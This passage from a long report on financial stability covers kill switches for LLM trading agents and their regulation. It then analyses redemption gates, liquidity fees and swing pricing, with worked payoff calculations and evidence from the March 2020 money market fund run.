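Canceling orders would do little against an agent that sells its whole position at once, because the order executes almost immediately. A kill switch for such an agent must also block new orders. RTS 6 also requires arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market. A stop-loss would have failed that condition in the simulation. But RTS 6 relies partly on people. Monitoring systems must alert staff within five seconds, and staff then decide what to do. The simulated freeze is automatic, which matters when a crash takes four minutes.

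RTS 6 does not mention AI, as the law firm Macfarlanes notes in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*. In a February 2026 briefing, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, said it expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in annual self-assessments. Under the briefing, trading counts as algorithmic if a computer determines any single detail of the order, even when people are involved, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. Trading by an LLM agent that chooses how many shares to sell would therefore seem to count, even if a person approves the trade. The briefing is not binding, as the law firm CMS points out in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

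In the United States, FINRA has only suggested that autonomous agents may need new forms of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

Retail customers mostly have to operate the kill switch themselves. At Robinhood, an agent has a separate account and can use only the money in it. The customer can disconnect the agent with one tap, but the company says it does not supervise or monitor customers' own agents and warns that they may be hard to stop in real time. It notifies customers when an agent trades, so a customer may find out that the agent has sold everything only after the sale.

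Published designs don't fill this gap. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading agents and found that none could halt trading without waiting for a language model. Code had been released for seven of them, and none of it enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. Wang and Saxena conclude that the designs fall below the standard already set for conventional algorithms. That judgment is a little harsh on research software that can't place orders, but anyone who connects it to a brokerage account will have to add the missing limits.

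### How far the results carry over

The sale probabilities are based on only nine answers in each situation, which makes some results uncertain. Wang and Saxena resampled those answers and found that 800 Gemini agents could turn the smaller outside sale into a crash in anywhere from none to all of the runs. The main crash results are much less sensitive to the small sample because DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time. The researchers also had Luna make live decisions during ten simulated minutes, and 200 agents caused a crash in nine of ten runs, the same as with the measured probabilities.

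The result on how many agents it takes to cause a crash is weaker. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run, and Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of the agentic accounts at Robinhood. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of a single stock. Judging by Robinhood's totals, its average agentic account held about $1,700 this autumn, so matching the simulated agents' holdings would take about 27,000 accounts fully invested in the same stock. Robinhood also told The Information that some customers appeared to use these accounts mainly for research.

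The agents are also simpler than many real ones. They must respond to a headline at once, without searching for confirmation. Luna asked for confirmation of some hoaxes, so an agent with access to other news sources might check before selling. The agents don't know that the controls exist, so the experiment can't show whether agents that knew about them would rush to sell before a freeze.

Every sell order in this market finds a buyer at some price, which is not true of a real exchange. In *CrashGym* (2026), another crash simulator for LLM agents, traders use an order book, and the simulator cancels any part of an urgent sell order that finds no buyer near the best price, so an agent may be unable to sell. Wang and Saxena's market also has only one stock, so it can't reproduce the trouble of August 2015, when halts in some securities made others harder to price.

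The most important assumption is that the value traders know what the share is worth, never run out of money and never leave. The freeze and the loss limit work by taking agents out of the market, and the market without agents recovers by design. When Wang and Saxena halved the value traders' buying, the larger outside sale lowered the price by 18.4% even without agents, and the two controls could at best return it to about that level.

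If LLM agents did much of the buying in a falling market, freezing them all at once would remove buyers as well as sellers, much as trading firms' private stops did in 2010. Freezing only sell orders might avoid this, but the experiment did not test that.

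## Redemption gates and the incentive to leave early

A fund pays departing investors out of its own assets, and a redemption gate limits how fast it has to do so. This spares the remaining investors the cost of forced sales, but a gate can also have a magnet effect, as a trading halt does, by prompting investors to leave before it is imposed.

A full suspension stops all withdrawals for a time, usually while the manager sells assets or works out what they are worth. A pro-rata cap limits total withdrawals in each period. If investors ask for more than the cap allows, each receives the same fraction of the amount requested. Under a notice period, every investor who withdraws must wait, perhaps for 90 days, and then receives the share price at that time. This gives the fund time to sell assets without rushing.

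### Suspending withdrawals at a bank

The theory of redemption gates goes back to a 1983 paper on bank runs by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig. They called the tool suspension of convertibility because the bank stops converting deposits into cash.

Suppose 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank, which lends the money out. Each dollar lent returns $2 at maturity but only $1 if the bank calls the loan in early. The bank promises $1.20 to anyone who withdraws early, and it knows that 25 depositors will need cash before the loans mature. Paying them uses up $30, and the other $70 grows to $140, or $1.87 for each of the 75 who wait. But if all 100 try to withdraw early, the bank runs out of money after paying 83 of them.

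Now the bank announces that it will pay the first 25 and then stop. Depositors who can wait know that $70 will remain invested whatever the others do. Waiting pays them at least $1.87 and withdrawing pays $1.20, so they wait, and the bank never has to turn anyone away. This works without calming anyone, as long as depositors understand the announcement and believe it.

Suspending withdrawals works well only if the bank knows how many people need cash. If it stops after 25 withdrawals and 35 people need cash, ten of them can't get their money when they have bills to pay. Diamond and Dybvig showed that deposit insurance works better than suspension when the number is uncertain.

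### A cap in the redemption game

Anand and colleagues' fund game has no gate, but their payoff formula can be used to calculate the effect of adding one. The figures in this part are new calculations and do not come from their paper.

The fund again has 50 investors, 30 of them active, but now it pays at most 10 redemptions. If more than 10 investors ask to leave, it picks 10 of them by lot. However many ask, an investor who stays then receives at least

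$$\frac{50-10\times 1.25}{50-10}\times 2\theta = 1.875\,\theta .$$

An investor who asks to leave receives 1 if the fund picks that request. Otherwise the investor stays in and receives $1.875\,\theta$, the same as those who chose to stay. So when everyone else is running, asking to leave is worthwhile only if $1.875\,\theta$ is less than 1, that is, if $\theta$ is below 0.533. Without the cap, a run was possible for $\theta$ up to 0.764.

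With a cap of $K$ redemptions, the upper edge of the range in which a run is possible is

$$\bar\theta_K=\frac{1}{R}\cdot\frac{N-K}{N-K(1+\lambda)} .$$

| Most the fund will pay out, as a share of all investors | Upper edge of the run range |
|---|---|
| No cap | 0.764 |
| 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 0.533 |
| 10% | 0.514 |
| 5% | 0.507 |

The lower edge stays at 0.5, so a 5% cap almost eliminates the range. Without a cap, a run was possible at $\theta=0.6$. With a 20% cap, an investor who stays receives at least 1.125 even if all the others ask to leave, and so has no reason to join them.

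When a run on the fund is justified, the cap spreads the loss more evenly. At $\theta=0.45$, all 30 active investors still ask to leave. With the cap, they receive 0.90 on average instead of 1, while the passive investors receive 0.84 instead of 0.56.

The cap limits forced sales regardless of the type of agent redeeming. Even if every Q-learning agent tries to leave a healthy fund, the fund sells only enough to pay 10 of them. The cap would also change what these agents learn, because redeeming would no longer always be safe. An agent whose request fails remains in the fund, and if the fund then defaults, the agent's score for redeeming falls. This might lead some agents to return to staying, although they redeemed even more in the version of the game where the fund could run out of cash.

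All these numbers assume the gate is already in place when investors make their choice. In most funds, investors can leave before the gate closes.

### Leaving before the gate closes

*Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (Cipriani, Martin, McCabe and Parigi, 2014) adds an earlier decision to a model like Diamond and Dybvig's. Some investors learn that a shock may have hit the fund's assets, but they find out only later how bad it is. If the fund will keep paying redemptions, they may prefer to wait, since they can still leave if the news is bad. If the fund might close a gate at that point, waiting could trap them, so they may redeem while they are still unsure, even though the fund could turn out to be sound. In the model, the possibility of a gate can therefore cause a run that would not otherwise have happened, which economists call a pre-emptive run.

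A simple rule captures the decision. An investor should leave today if

$$p\,L>c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the gate closes before the next opportunity to leave, $L$ is the loss from being locked in and $c$ is the cost of leaving now. The loss could be a fall in the share price, or the interest on a loan to pay wages in the meantime. The cost might be a trading charge or some lost income. If being locked in would cost 5% and leaving costs 0.1%, the investor should leave once the chance of a gate passes 2%.

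People often miss such a small margin, and for a small investor, ignoring it can be sensible. Someone with $20,000 in the fund would pay $20 to leave. At a 3% chance of a gate, staying has an expected cost of $30, so leaving saves $10 on average. Few savers would check a fund's accounts every morning for that, and most would struggle to tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance. A corporate treasurer with $50 million would save an average of $25,000 by leaving and has staff to make the decision. A monitoring agent makes the calculation worthwhile for the saver too, because checking one more number adds almost nothing to the agent's running cost.

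The chance of a gate also depends on who has already left. If many agents use similar estimates and all leave when they put that chance at 2%, their withdrawals drain the fund's cash and make a gate much more likely. An investor who planned to wait until the chance reached 10% may have to leave minutes later.

### The 30 percent threshold

US prime money market funds provided a large real-world test of redemption gates in March 2020. These funds hold short-term debt of companies and banks, and many businesses use them almost like a bank account. Under a reform that took effect in October 2016, a fund's board could suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days, charge departing investors a fee of up to 2%, or do both once the fund's weekly liquid assets fell below 30% of its total assets. Weekly liquid assets are cash, government debt and other holdings that turn into cash within a week.

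Two of the five SEC commissioners voted against the reform (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*). Commissioner Kara Stein warned that investors would rush to redeem as a gate became more likely, and that a run on one fund could spread to others. ICI, the funds' trade body, responded to the New York Fed's blog post on pre-emptive runs in *“Preemptive Runs” and Money Market Fund Gates and Fees*. It called the theory interesting but doubted that it would hold in practice.

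Withdrawals push a fund toward such a threshold because the fund normally pays them out of its liquid assets. A fund that starts with 35% in weekly liquid assets reaches 30% after investors withdraw about 7% of its total assets. Institutional prime funds, which serve businesses and other large investors, lost nearly 3% of their assets a day during the run. At that rate, a fund starting at 35% would reach 30% in less than three days.

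Between 9 and 20 March 2020, investors withdrew $96 billion from these institutional funds, about 30% of their assets. In the month before, a fund's liquid assets had made no measurable difference to its flows. During the run, a fund whose weekly liquid assets were 6.5 percentage points lower (one standard deviation) lost an additional 0.9% of its assets a day. Li and colleagues also found that outflows became more sensitive to weekly liquid assets as the level of those assets neared 30%. Among funds with levels below 40%, the same 6.5-point difference was associated with additional outflows of about 2% a day, a third more than among funds above 50%.

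Li and colleagues tested whether investors fled these funds simply because the funds were short of cash. They looked at daily liquid assets, which turn into cash overnight and should matter even more to someone worried about being paid. Funds published this figure every day as well, but it was not tied to gates or fees and had no significant effect on outflows. They also examined the 2008 run, when prime funds lost a similar share of their money and no gate rule existed. Withdrawals did not speed up then as funds approached 30%.

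The comparison with 2008 is the weaker of these tests because funds did not yet have to publish their liquid assets daily, so investors could hardly have reacted to the figures. The test using daily liquid assets avoids this problem and gives good evidence that the threshold itself drove some of the withdrawals. It does not show that the whole run was pre-emptive, since some businesses needed cash for their own reasons and even funds with plenty of liquid assets had large outflows.

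The study also cannot separate the effect of gates from that of fees, because the same threshold allowed both. Fund companies, including J.P. Morgan's asset management arm, told the SEC that their clients feared gates more. In a survey, that firm's institutional clients said they regarded the 30% threshold as a bright line. By then ICI had changed its view and reported that the possibility of a gate in particular had led investors to redeem heavily.

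No fund imposed a gate or a fee. Only one fell below the 30% threshold, and investors kept leaving it until it decided to close in July. According to the SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023), the threshold also gave managers an incentive to keep the liquid assets they held for emergencies instead of using them to pay investors, and this appears to have contributed to sales of longer-term debt in a market that had almost frozen.

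In 2023 the SEC removed both the link to the 30% threshold and the temporary gate. Some fund companies had asked it to drop the threshold but let boards impose a gate whenever they judged it best for investors. The SEC refused, because investors would still fear a gate and would have less idea when to expect one. A fund can still permanently suspend withdrawals if its board has decided to liquidate it and it meets conditions such as having less than 10% in weekly liquid assets. The SEC also raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50% and required institutional prime funds to charge a fee on days of heavy withdrawals.

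Savers reacted more slowly than businesses in March 2020. Withdrawals from retail prime funds began a week later and came to about 11% of assets in three weeks, compared with 30% in two weeks at the institutional funds open to the public. Retail funds held about 44% of all prime fund assets in March 2023, so this delay probably helps considerably to keep the sector stable. Agents that read every fund's daily figures on behalf of savers could remove much of the delay. They would still have less reason to hurry than a business that has to pay wages, because a saver can often do without the money for ten days.

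Laboratory evidence from people also casts doubt on gates. In *Redemption fees and gates in the lab* (Kiss, Rosa García and Voellmy, 2025), participants could withdraw from a simulated money market fund before any restriction applied. Gates did not make them less likely to run, but fees had a fairly small deterrent effect that took time to appear.

In an experiment on distressed banks, Davis and Reilly (2016), in *On Freezing Depositor Funds at Financially Distressed Banks*, found that repayment terms after a suspension could make runs much less likely if they protected depositors who had kept their money in the bank. Telling depositors about earlier withdrawals made these terms less effective, which is a concern if AI agents can track withdrawals more closely than people do.

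### Property and private credit funds

The problem is acute for property funds because a building can take months to sell. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, Standard Life suspended withdrawals from its UK property fund on 4 July, and Aviva and M&G suspended theirs the next day. This fits Stein's warning that a gate at one fund can make investors in other funds expect one too. But all three funds owned similar buildings and faced the same bad news, so the timing alone doesn't prove contagion.

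In 2020 the UK regulator, the FCA, proposed making investors in such funds give 90 to 180 days' notice before withdrawing. Under that rule no investor can withdraw at today's price, however fast they act. A nervous investor may still give notice early, but the fund then has months to prepare for the withdrawal.

Private credit funds lend to companies that have no publicly traded shares. Private credit roughly doubled in five years, according to *A Policymaker’s View of Financial Stability* (Cook, 2025), a speech by a governor of the US Federal Reserve. In the simplest funds, investors lock up their money for five to seven years or longer, so they cannot rush to withdraw it. Funds sold to individual savers let them leave earlier, usually by buying back a limited share of the fund every quarter.

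Those limits took effect at several funds in 2026. Blackstone capped withdrawals from its flagship private credit fund in June after requests rose in the second quarter, joining other managers that had already done so, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Blackstone private credit fund caps withdrawals as redemption requests surge* (2026). Kelly (2026) reported in *Blackstone private credit fund continues to restrict investors selling shares* that the fund was still restricting withdrawals in September. Its shares do not trade on an exchange, so investors depend on the fund to buy them back.

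In the September figures, investors asked to withdraw about 10% of the Blackstone fund, or $4.3 billion, and about 16% of a $31 billion fund run by Cliffwater, according to *A Five Percent Cap Is Not an Exit* (2026). Both funds applied the same cap and paid 5%, so a Blackstone investor received about half of the amount requested and a Cliffwater investor less than a third.

Under a fixed redemption cap, an investor's wait depends heavily on how much others ask to redeem. If requests stayed at 16% of the fund's shares each quarter, a Cliffwater investor who asked to redeem all their remaining shares every quarter would still have about 22% of the original shares after a year. If every investor did the same, that investor would still have 81%.

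It is hard to say how much of the demand came from the caps. Both funds had also limited withdrawals in the previous quarter, so some of the September requests were probably left over from then. Pro-rata payment also gives investors a reason to exaggerate. Someone who wants to withdraw 30% of a holding, and expects the fund to pay five-sixteenths of each request, would have to request 96%. If everyone does this, the fund pays a smaller share of each request and investors have to exaggerate further. An agent told to raise a certain sum could work this out from the fund's published figures, so the size of the queue would become an even poorer guide to how many investors want to leave.

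### Rare gates and permanent caps

A rare, discretionary gate lets investors withdraw freely in normal times. That suits people who use a fund to hold cash, but it makes leaving just before the board acts valuable. Bad news can raise the chance of a gate from almost nothing to more than 2% within hours, and every agent that applies the rule above will then want to leave at once. Keeping the trigger secret does not remove the incentive, because an agent needs only a rough estimate of that chance.

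Investors have less to anticipate when a cap is permanent and they know about it from the start. Those who might need all their money quickly can stay out of the fund or demand a higher return. *Can Redemption Fees Prevent Runs on Funds?* similarly concludes that a fee imposed only in extraordinary times often leaves a fund open to a pre-emptive run, while one that applies whenever redemption requests pass a threshold, even in normal times, can prevent runs if the fund sets it correctly.

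Even so, a permanent 5% cap on the whole fund does not end the race to withdraw. If investors ask for 4% this quarter, they all get their money, but if they ask for 16% next quarter, they get less than a third of it. An agent that expects the larger queue has a strong reason to ask now. The cap does reduce the damage from this race, because the fund never sells more than 5% a quarter.

A cap on each investor's own withdrawals deals with this more directly, and some hedge funds use one. If every investor may withdraw up to a quarter of their holding every three months, the amount one investor receives no longer depends on how many others ask, so investors gain nothing by asking before others or by asking for more than they want. The drawback is that an investor who urgently needs more than the cap allows has to wait, even when nobody else is leaving and the fund has plenty of cash.

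For money market funds, a milder version could work better, since many of their investors would not accept a withdrawal cap on most of their cash. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 proposal by McCabe and others under which investors could withdraw most of their money at any time but would have to wait to withdraw a small fraction of their recent balance. Because the fraction depends on recent balances, an investor who leaves today still has some money in the fund tomorrow. On that part of the balance, a program that reacts in milliseconds has no advantage over a person who takes a day.

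Learning agents would probably respond differently to rare limits than to permanent ones. A gate that closes once in ten years, like a market-wide trading halt, gives a Q-learning agent too little experience to learn to redeem before it closes, though being caught once might make the agent avoid the fund for good. A quarterly cap would give it regular experience of partial payment. An LLM agent could read about either limit in the fund's prospectus.

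## Charging those who leave: liquidity fees and swing pricing

Unlike a gate, a redemption charge lets all investors leave immediately but makes them cover the cost of the asset sales they cause. If the charge is the right size, it removes their incentive to redeem before others do.

### Who pays for the sales

Suppose a fund has 1,000 shares and owns $10,000 of bonds, so its NAV is $10 a share. One afternoon, investors redeem 100 shares. The fund works out its NAV that evening, owes them $1,000, and sells bonds over the next few days to raise the money. If selling costs 2% of the bonds' value, it has to sell $1,020 worth. That leaves $8,980 for the other 900 shares, or $9.98 each. If investors redeem 500 shares instead, the remaining 500 are worth only $9.80 each.

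Investors who leave a fund avoid the cost of the trades needed to pay them because the fund sets their price before it trades. In *Swing Pricing*, a review of the research, Capponi, Glasserman and Weber (2023) trace the first-mover advantage to this delay.

Swing pricing lowers the price paid to investors who leave by a percentage called the swing factor. With a factor of 2%, they receive $9.80 a share. The fund owes $980 for 100 shares, sells $1,000 of bonds to raise it, and the remaining 900 shares are still worth $10 each. A fund can adjust its price every day, which is called full swing pricing, or only when net withdrawals exceed a swing threshold, such as 1% of its assets, which is called partial swing pricing. The price moves up on days of heavy purchases, because buying bonds also costs money.

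Everyone who trades on a given day gets the same swung price, so someone who buys on a day of heavy withdrawals pays $9.80 for a share worth $10. Dual pricing avoids this by setting separate prices for buyers and sellers. An anti-dilution levy leaves the published NAV unchanged and adds a charge to investors' orders. A liquidity fee works in much the same way, and the term is most common for money market funds. In every case the money stays in the fund. Ordinary sales charges go to brokers, so they don't compensate the investors who stay.

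### Adding a charge to the redemption game

The fund game of Anand and colleagues has no charge, so the calculations that follow are new. Suppose a redeeming investor receives $R_1(1-s)$ instead of $R_1$, where $s$ is the charge. The fund now has to sell less to pay each leaver, and if $W$ investors redeem, each one who stays receives

$$\frac{N-W(1+\lambda)(1-s)}{N-W}\,R_1R\,\theta .$$

With the same values as before (50 investors, 30 of them active, and a selling cost $\lambda$ of 0.25), the charge has the following effect.

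| Charge, $s$ | Everyone redeems if $\theta$ is below | Everyone stays if $\theta$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 15% | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Between the two values, a run and no run are both possible. A 10% charge removes almost two-thirds of that range and a 20% charge removes all of it. To pay a leaver 0.80, the fund has to sell assets worth exactly 1.00, which is that investor's own share of the fund. In general this happens when

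$$s=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

Staying then pays $2\theta$ however many others leave.

The resulting cutoff of 0.40 is below the 0.5 that Anand and colleagues use to separate justified withdrawals from panic. At $\theta=0.45$, one share's worth of assets will earn 0.90 if the fund keeps it but 0.80 if the fund sells it in a hurry. Investors as a group therefore do better by staying, and the full charge makes staying better for each investor too.

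A selling cost of 25% is extreme. If the cost were 2%, a run would be possible only between 0.50 and 0.51, and a charge of just under 2% would rule it out.

Liquidity fees and swing pricing only require investors to compare two payoffs, not to hesitate or calm down. A program can make that comparison at least as reliably as a person. Kiss and colleagues found in the laboratory that people can be slow to respond to a fee.

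A full charge should also make the LLM investors agree. At $\theta=0.55$ they split because they made different assumptions about how many others would leave. With the charge, staying pays 1.10 and redeeming pays 0.80 whichever of those assumptions they make. An LLM agent would still need to know that the charge covered the whole cost, and real funds rarely make that clear.

### Why the charge only delays the hot stove effect

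The hot stove effect can make a Q-learning agent redeem from a healthy fund even when other investors' withdrawals can't hurt it. In the earlier example with $\theta=0.8$, staying looked worse than redeeming after five defaults in a row. Under the full charge, redeeming pays 0.80 instead of 1, so staying looks worse only after seven defaults in a row, which lower its score from 1.6 to 0.77.

The chance that any given seven rounds all end in default is about 1 in 78,000, compared with 1 in 3,000 for five rounds. The charge makes the mistake much rarer, but an agent that plays long enough will still make it. Defaults spread over slightly more rounds can also cause the mistake. To make the agent withstand 19 defaults in a row, a fund would have to keep about 80% of the redemption payment, which no investor would accept.

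The full charge does stop the mistake from spreading, because the investors who remain are no worse off even if many agents leave for no good reason.

A Q-learning agent would learn much less from partial swing pricing. If the 20% charge applied to only one in 20 of its redemptions, redeeming would pay 0.99 on average, hardly less than without the charge. The agents in the game observe the fund's health but not the day's withdrawals, so they couldn't learn to avoid redeeming on days when the charge applied.

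### Why the charge should grow with withdrawals

The game assumes that the cost of selling each bond stays the same however many the fund sells. *Swing Pricing for Mutual Funds* (Capponi, Glasserman and Weber, 2019) models a fund whose sales push the price down further as they grow. Some of its investors redeem only after they see the share price fall, and by then the price reflects the cost of their own withdrawals. The others, called first movers, work out how far the price will fall once everyone has reacted. They redeem immediately, before the fund begins to sell.

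In one example, a fund holds $30 million of corporate bonds, which suddenly lose 5% of their value. Investors redeem in proportion to the fall in the share price, so a 10% fall leads to withdrawals of 8.6%. In a typical market, selling $1 million of the bonds lowers their price by 1%. If there are no first movers, withdrawals then add 1.7 percentage points to the original 5% fall. In a bad market, where the same sale lowers the price by 2.5%, they add 9.1 points. If at least 70% of investors are first movers in the bad market, the fund fails because each further sale lowers the price so much that the fund can't raise the cash it owes.

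The charge that removes the first movers' advantage is

$$\frac{\pi k}{1-k}\times\text{the initial fall},$$

where $\pi$ is the proportion of first movers. The number $k$ shows how much further the price falls in the first round of withdrawals for each point it has already fallen. It is about 0.26 in the typical market and 0.64 in the bad one. With 70% first movers and an initial fall of 5%, the formula gives a charge of 1.2% of the original share price in the typical market and 6.3% in the bad one. Many European funds limit their swing factor to 2%, and US rules do the same.

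The right charge moves the cost from one group of investors to another and also reduces how much the fund sells. First movers no longer gain by leaving before the rest, so fewer of them leave. With 60% first movers, the damage they do in the bad market is 50 times as large as in the typical one, but the charge needed to prevent it is only five times as large. Capponi and colleagues also find that when several funds own the same bonds, each needs a smaller adjustment if all of them use swing pricing than if only some do.

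First movers in the model behave like institutions, and the slower investors behave more like ordinary savers. AI agents could make savers act more like first movers. If savers' agents anticipated other investors' withdrawals, the share of first movers in a fund could rise from 50% to 75%. In the bad market, the fund would then fail after a price fall it would otherwise have survived. But agents that can anticipate withdrawals could also take account of a charge for leaving.

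### What happened when funds charged

The strongest evidence that charges reduce withdrawals comes from Britain. Jin, Kacperczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Swing Pricing and Fragility in Open-end Mutual Funds*, used confidential records of 224 corporate bond funds from 2006 to 2016. They counted a month as stressful if the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, was in the top quarter of its range. In such months, the average fund that paid leavers the unadjusted NAV lost £8.86 million, compared with £0.2 million for the average fund with swing or dual pricing.

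Cautious investors might prefer funds with swing pricing, which would produce the same pattern. To rule this out, Jin and colleagues examined 34 funds that introduced swing pricing during the period. The same investor was less likely to redeem in a stressful month after the change than before it. Institutions changed their behavior the most, perhaps because they understood the charge better or traded often enough to learn about it. Both explanations suggest that AI agents would respond to a charge too.

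Swing pricing also has drawbacks in calm periods. In an earlier version of the study, *Swing pricing and fragility in open-end mutual funds* (Jin, Kacperczyk and colleagues, 2019), funds that adjusted their prices attracted fewer new investors. Their returns also differed more from those of the market indexes they were supposed to follow, because the adjustments made their prices jump.

Other research is less encouraging about severe stress. Capponi and colleagues describe a study by Ulf Lewrick and Jochen Schanz that compared 645 bond funds in Luxembourg, where swing pricing was allowed, with 1,233 in the United States, where it wasn't. In normal times, poor returns led to smaller withdrawals from the Luxembourg funds than from the American ones. During the taper tantrum, the bond sell-off of mid-2013, the two groups fared about the same. Jin and colleagues list that sell-off among their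 stressful periods, but the review notes that the VIX peaked at 20.5, below Jin and colleagues' threshold of about 23. The two studies may therefore have measured different kinds of stress.

These tools faced a harder test in March 2020. Claessens and Lewrick (2021), in *Open-ended bond funds*, found that bond funds had to sell assets on a large scale despite their tools for handling withdrawals. According to Bloomberg's (2021) report on their analysis, swing pricing made little difference. ESMA figures show that funds that applied swing pricing lost 6.7% of their assets to withdrawals, compared with 6.3% for funds that could have applied it but didn't.

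This comparison is a little unfair to swing pricing, because the funds that used it held fewer easily sold assets and might have lost much more without it. In *Does Swing Pricing Reduce Investment Funds' Liquidity Risk*, a study for the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, Wu, Wong and Fong found that swing pricing could reduce withdrawals in March 2020, though several factors may have limited the effect.

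The results were probably weak partly because the charges were too small. In Jin and colleagues' sample, partial-swing funds raised or lowered their prices by an average of only 0.57% on the days they made an adjustment. Research on bond prices from 2013 to 2022, also cited in the review, found that swing pricing made prices less volatile but not by enough to offset the effect of ownership by funds with hard-to-sell assets, which the researchers attributed to insufficient adjustments. A fixed swing factor can be too large when withdrawals are just above the threshold and too small when they are very heavy.

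### The rules in the United States and Europe

US mutual funds have been allowed to use swing pricing since November 2018, but by late 2022 none had done so. Part of the reason is that many orders pass through brokers and retirement plans. An industry study estimated that a fund may not yet have received 30% of a day's orders when it sets its NAV, so it can't be sure how large the day's withdrawals are.

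In November 2022, the SEC proposed requiring most open-end funds to use swing pricing. A fund would have had to lower its price whenever net withdrawals exceeded 1% of its assets. Orders would have received that day's price only if they reached the fund before it set its net asset value. In August 2024, the SEC adopted some of the proposal's reporting requirements but left out swing pricing and the order deadline.

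The SEC had also proposed swing pricing for institutional prime money market funds, but in 2023 it chose a mandatory liquidity fee instead. If net withdrawals exceed 5% of the fund's assets in a day, the fund must charge investors who withdraw that day the estimated cost of selling a proportional slice of its portfolio, including the effect of the sales on prices. A fund that can't estimate the cost must charge 1%, and a fund whose estimated cost is below 0.01% need not charge anything.

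The European Union's Directive 2024/927 requires the manager of an open-ended fund to select at least two tools from a list that includes gates, longer notice periods, redemption fees, swing pricing, dual pricing and anti-dilution levies. Swing pricing and dual pricing can't be the only two, and a money market fund needs only one tool. A fund can therefore comply without any charge, for example by choosing a gate and a longer notice period. The directive gave member states until 16 April 2026 to bring its rules into national law.

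### Estimating the cost in a bad market

A fund has to set the charge before it knows what its assets will sell for. Even afterwards, estimates of how much a sale moved the price vary widely. In the research behind Capponi and colleagues' typical market, the estimated price impact of a $1 million bond sale ranges from 0.4% to 1.9%, depending on the year and the method.

In the redemption game, a charge based on an outdated estimate of selling costs can leave a fund exposed to runs. Suppose a fund charges 4.8%, which is enough when $\lambda$ is 0.05, and selling costs then jump to 0.25. A run is now possible for $\theta$ between 0.48 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 to 0.76 without the charge, so the range is only about a third narrower.

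A charge that is too small can still help a great deal. If the fund charges 20% and $\lambda$ turns out to be 0.50, a run is possible when $\theta$ is between 0.40 and 0.55. With no charge, a run would be possible at any $\theta$ above 0.5, even if the investments were certain to succeed.

In 2020 the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 272 British funds, 202 of which could use swing pricing. The survey found that funds often did not tailor the trigger points for their tools, or some of their price calculations, to the individual fund (Regulation Tomorrow, 2021). A standard charge may be right on average but too low for a fund whose bonds are unusually hard to sell. An AI agent that estimated selling costs better than the fund did could look for such funds. If selling costs 3% and the fund charges 1%, each investor who leaves still passes two-thirds of the cost to those who stay.

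Charging too much penalizes investors who need their money for reasons unrelated to a run. If the fund uses a single swung price, buyers also get a bargain, and a program could search for funds that had lowered their prices too far. A fee on redemptions alone would not create that opportunity.

Managers can update their estimates more often. In March 2020, more than two-thirds of asset managers in a Luxembourg survey reviewed their swing factors daily instead of monthly or quarterly. The review also mentions a proposal to set the charge by comparing a fund's NAV with the price buyers will pay for a similar exchange-traded fund. That would work on many bad days, but in August 2015 the prices of some exchange-traded funds became unreliable.

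To calculate the right charge, a fund needs to know how many first movers would redeem after a fall in prices if there were no charge. If the charge works, they stay, and the fund can no longer observe how many would have left.

### Agents that predict the threshold

Partial swing pricing creates a sudden jump in the charge. With a threshold of 1% and a factor of 2%, leavers pay nothing if net withdrawals are 0.9% of the fund, but 2% if they are 1.1%. Suppose an investor wants to take $30 million out of a $1 billion fund while other investors' purchases and withdrawals balance out. Redeeming it all at once would cost the investor $600,000. Redeeming $7.5 million a day for four days would cost the investor nothing, and the remaining investors would bear the cost of any sales the fund made to meet the withdrawals.

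Funds keep their thresholds secret to prevent this, and they don't announce which days they adjust the price. An investor can't tell from a price of $9.80 alone whether it is the true NAV or a swung one. But a program could compare the fund's daily return with that of its benchmark index. If the two usually differ by about 0.1 percentage points, a gap of 0.57 points on one day is easy to spot. The program could gradually estimate the threshold by matching such days with the fund's size, where the fund publishes it. It could start by guessing 1% or 3%, the most common thresholds in Jin and colleagues' data.

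Capponi and colleagues doubt that anyone could exploit a well-designed mechanism in a fund with many investors, because no investor knows what the others will do that day. This uncertainty remains an obstacle for a single agent. Many agents running on the same model could also fail, because if each keeps its order small to avoid the threshold and all of them choose the same day, their combined orders will cross it.

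An agent could still leave a day early to avoid the fee. By the rule given for gates, if a fund might charge 1% tomorrow and leaving today costs 0.05%, leaving today is cheaper on average once the chance of the charge passes 5%. The US money fund fee has a published trigger, so an agent needs to forecast only the day's withdrawals and the likely size of the fee.

Secrecy also weakens the charge, because investors won't stay to avoid a charge they don't know about. Capponi and colleagues argue that swing pricing reduces total selling costs only if investors understand it. They recommend telling investors how the mechanism works and making the charge rise with withdrawals. A charge that rises smoothly from zero has no threshold to guess, so a fund could publish the formula without helping anyone evade it. An agent that expected heavy withdrawals tomorrow would still have a reason to leave today,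 but each agent that did so would raise today's charge for everyone else leaving.

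## Spreading out automated selling

Investors who rely on the same model or risk rule can all sell on the same day, even if none of them is trying to sell before the others. Several proposals would make this rarer, so that fewer sell-offs need a trading halt. Kohli tested a wide range of them in a simulation of AI-run wealth management.

### A market of AI-managed portfolios

Kohli's market contains 20 large US shares and advances one day at a time. Prices follow real daily returns from 1990 to 2022, shuffled in blocks, plus the effect of the agents' own trading. In the main version, agents manage 5% of the market. Clients normally hold 30% to 90% of their wealth in shares. An agent revises its choice of shares when the client consults it.

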